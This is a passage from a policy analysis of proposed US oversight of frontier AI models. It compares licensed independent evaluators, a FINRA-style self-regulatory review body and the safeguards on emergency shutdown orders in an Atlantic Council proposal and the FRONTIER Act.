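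The bill would protect licensed evaluators from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Few firms might accept the work without some protection, but the protection would also give evaluators less reason to be careful. Choosing the evaluator at random would reduce the pressure to please developers, provided there were enough competent evaluators. Congress's auditors would have to report every year on the number of evaluators, their capacity, their independence and any barriers to new ones. A similar report on credit ratings might have revealed much earlier that the market was closed.

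None of these institutions solves the measurement problem. The Council on Foreign Relations article points out that models soon get nearly perfect scores on public tests, that evaluators often don't report how uncertain their results are, and that a certificate becomes unreliable when a model changes. Competing evaluators may find better methods, but their results may not be comparable. A single standard-setter avoids that problem, but any bias in its standard affects every developer.

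### The FINRA-style proposal

Under Hassabis's plan, developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. The reviewing body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

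Some parts of the plan would protect entrants. It would exempt models below the frontier and treat foreign, open and closed models alike. Hassabis also wants the body to develop secret tests independently of the developers. But the body would define "frontier" through its own benchmarks, so whoever controlled those benchmarks would decide which competitors needed permission. His essay doesn't explain who would appoint the board, how a developer could appeal or what would happen if a review took longer than 30 days.

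Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) report in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that three competitors, Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, praised the idea, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump that the idea of a national AI regulator was flawed. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all favour outside testing and a body that can limit access to dangerous models. Leading companies may agree because they see the same danger, but Salop and Scheffman showed that they can also profit together from a costly rule if barriers keep newcomers out.

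FINRA tries to limit the industry's influence by requiring public members of its board to outnumber industry members. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns of "composition drift", in which the public members develop conflicts of interest. On a board with eight public and seven industry members, one public member who hoped for a job at a developer could give the industry side a majority.

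The article proposes letting companies pay for shared testing tools but not for the people who define what "safe" means. This would address the most serious conflict of interest, though a developer that builds the tools could still design them to suit its own models best. Compulsory fees, set by law and based on revenue, would fund the testers without making them depend on the goodwill of the largest payers.

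Ramzanali and Lenhart make the more basic objection that an AI body could end up writing its own mandate. FINRA enforces securities laws that Congress passed, and the SEC supervises it, whereas an AI body would have no comparable laws behind it. They prefer a new public agency, and cite the advocacy group Better Markets, which finds little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with the SEC's supervision. A power to coordinate a slowdown needs government control most of all, because of the antitrust risk.

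The Trump administration considered a similar plan in July, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that officials had circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory organisation, but the order had stalled.

### Limits on emergency orders

Even a well-designed review needs an emergency power to stop a dangerous model quickly, and that power is the easiest part of the system to misuse. The Atlantic Council article, written after the Fable 5 shutdown, proposes limits on it, and the FRONTIER Act contains more detailed limits.

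| | Atlantic Council article | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Written finding of broad, ongoing harm | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Notice to Congress | Within 48 hours | Within 3 days |
| Expiry | 30 days, unless renewed with new evidence | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable after a new finding |
| Challenge | Appeal | Hearing at the Commerce Department, then a federal court |

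The 30-day expiry in the Atlantic Council's version would not have brought Fable 5 back sooner, because the shutdown lasted only 19 days. The 48-hour notice would have mattered more, since members of Congress would have seen the government's evidence by 14 June. The requirement of ongoing harm seems too strict because, read literally, it would stop officials from acting against a model that was about to help someone build a weapon. A developer could also exploit it to keep a dangerous model on sale.

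The FRONTIER Act allows earlier action. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The commerce secretary would normally have to give the developer a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order. The secretary could skip this step if the danger seemed too urgent, but would have to explain why in writing. The developer could request a hearing within ten days and would get a decision within 30 more days. The developer would also see all the information behind the order, including any competitor's report, and the department would have to show that the evidence was adequate.

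A provisional order could still do a lot of damage. The secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, and courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final one replaced it. A 19-day shutdown could begin and end before a judge saw the evidence. A faster hearing, perhaps within a week, would fix most of this problem.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) has sponsors from both parties but has made little progress. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July (LegiScan, 2026, *FRONTIER Act*). In August one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted the committee to consider it in September and, after the attack on Hugging Face, to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). As of mid-September, the House had not taken up any of the AI bills its committees had approved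 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By early December there were no reports of a committee vote on the bill or of an amended text.

The July text does not require approval before a release, so there is no approval queue for competitors to exploit. It would also make its emergency procedure the only legal way for the government to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but officials could avoid that limit by giving another reason, such as espionage. The procedure covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which by Anthropic's account excludes most of the Claude models released in 2026. The government would gain no new emergency power over the excluded models, but it could still use export controls, as it did in June, without the procedure's hearing, deadlines or notice to Congress.
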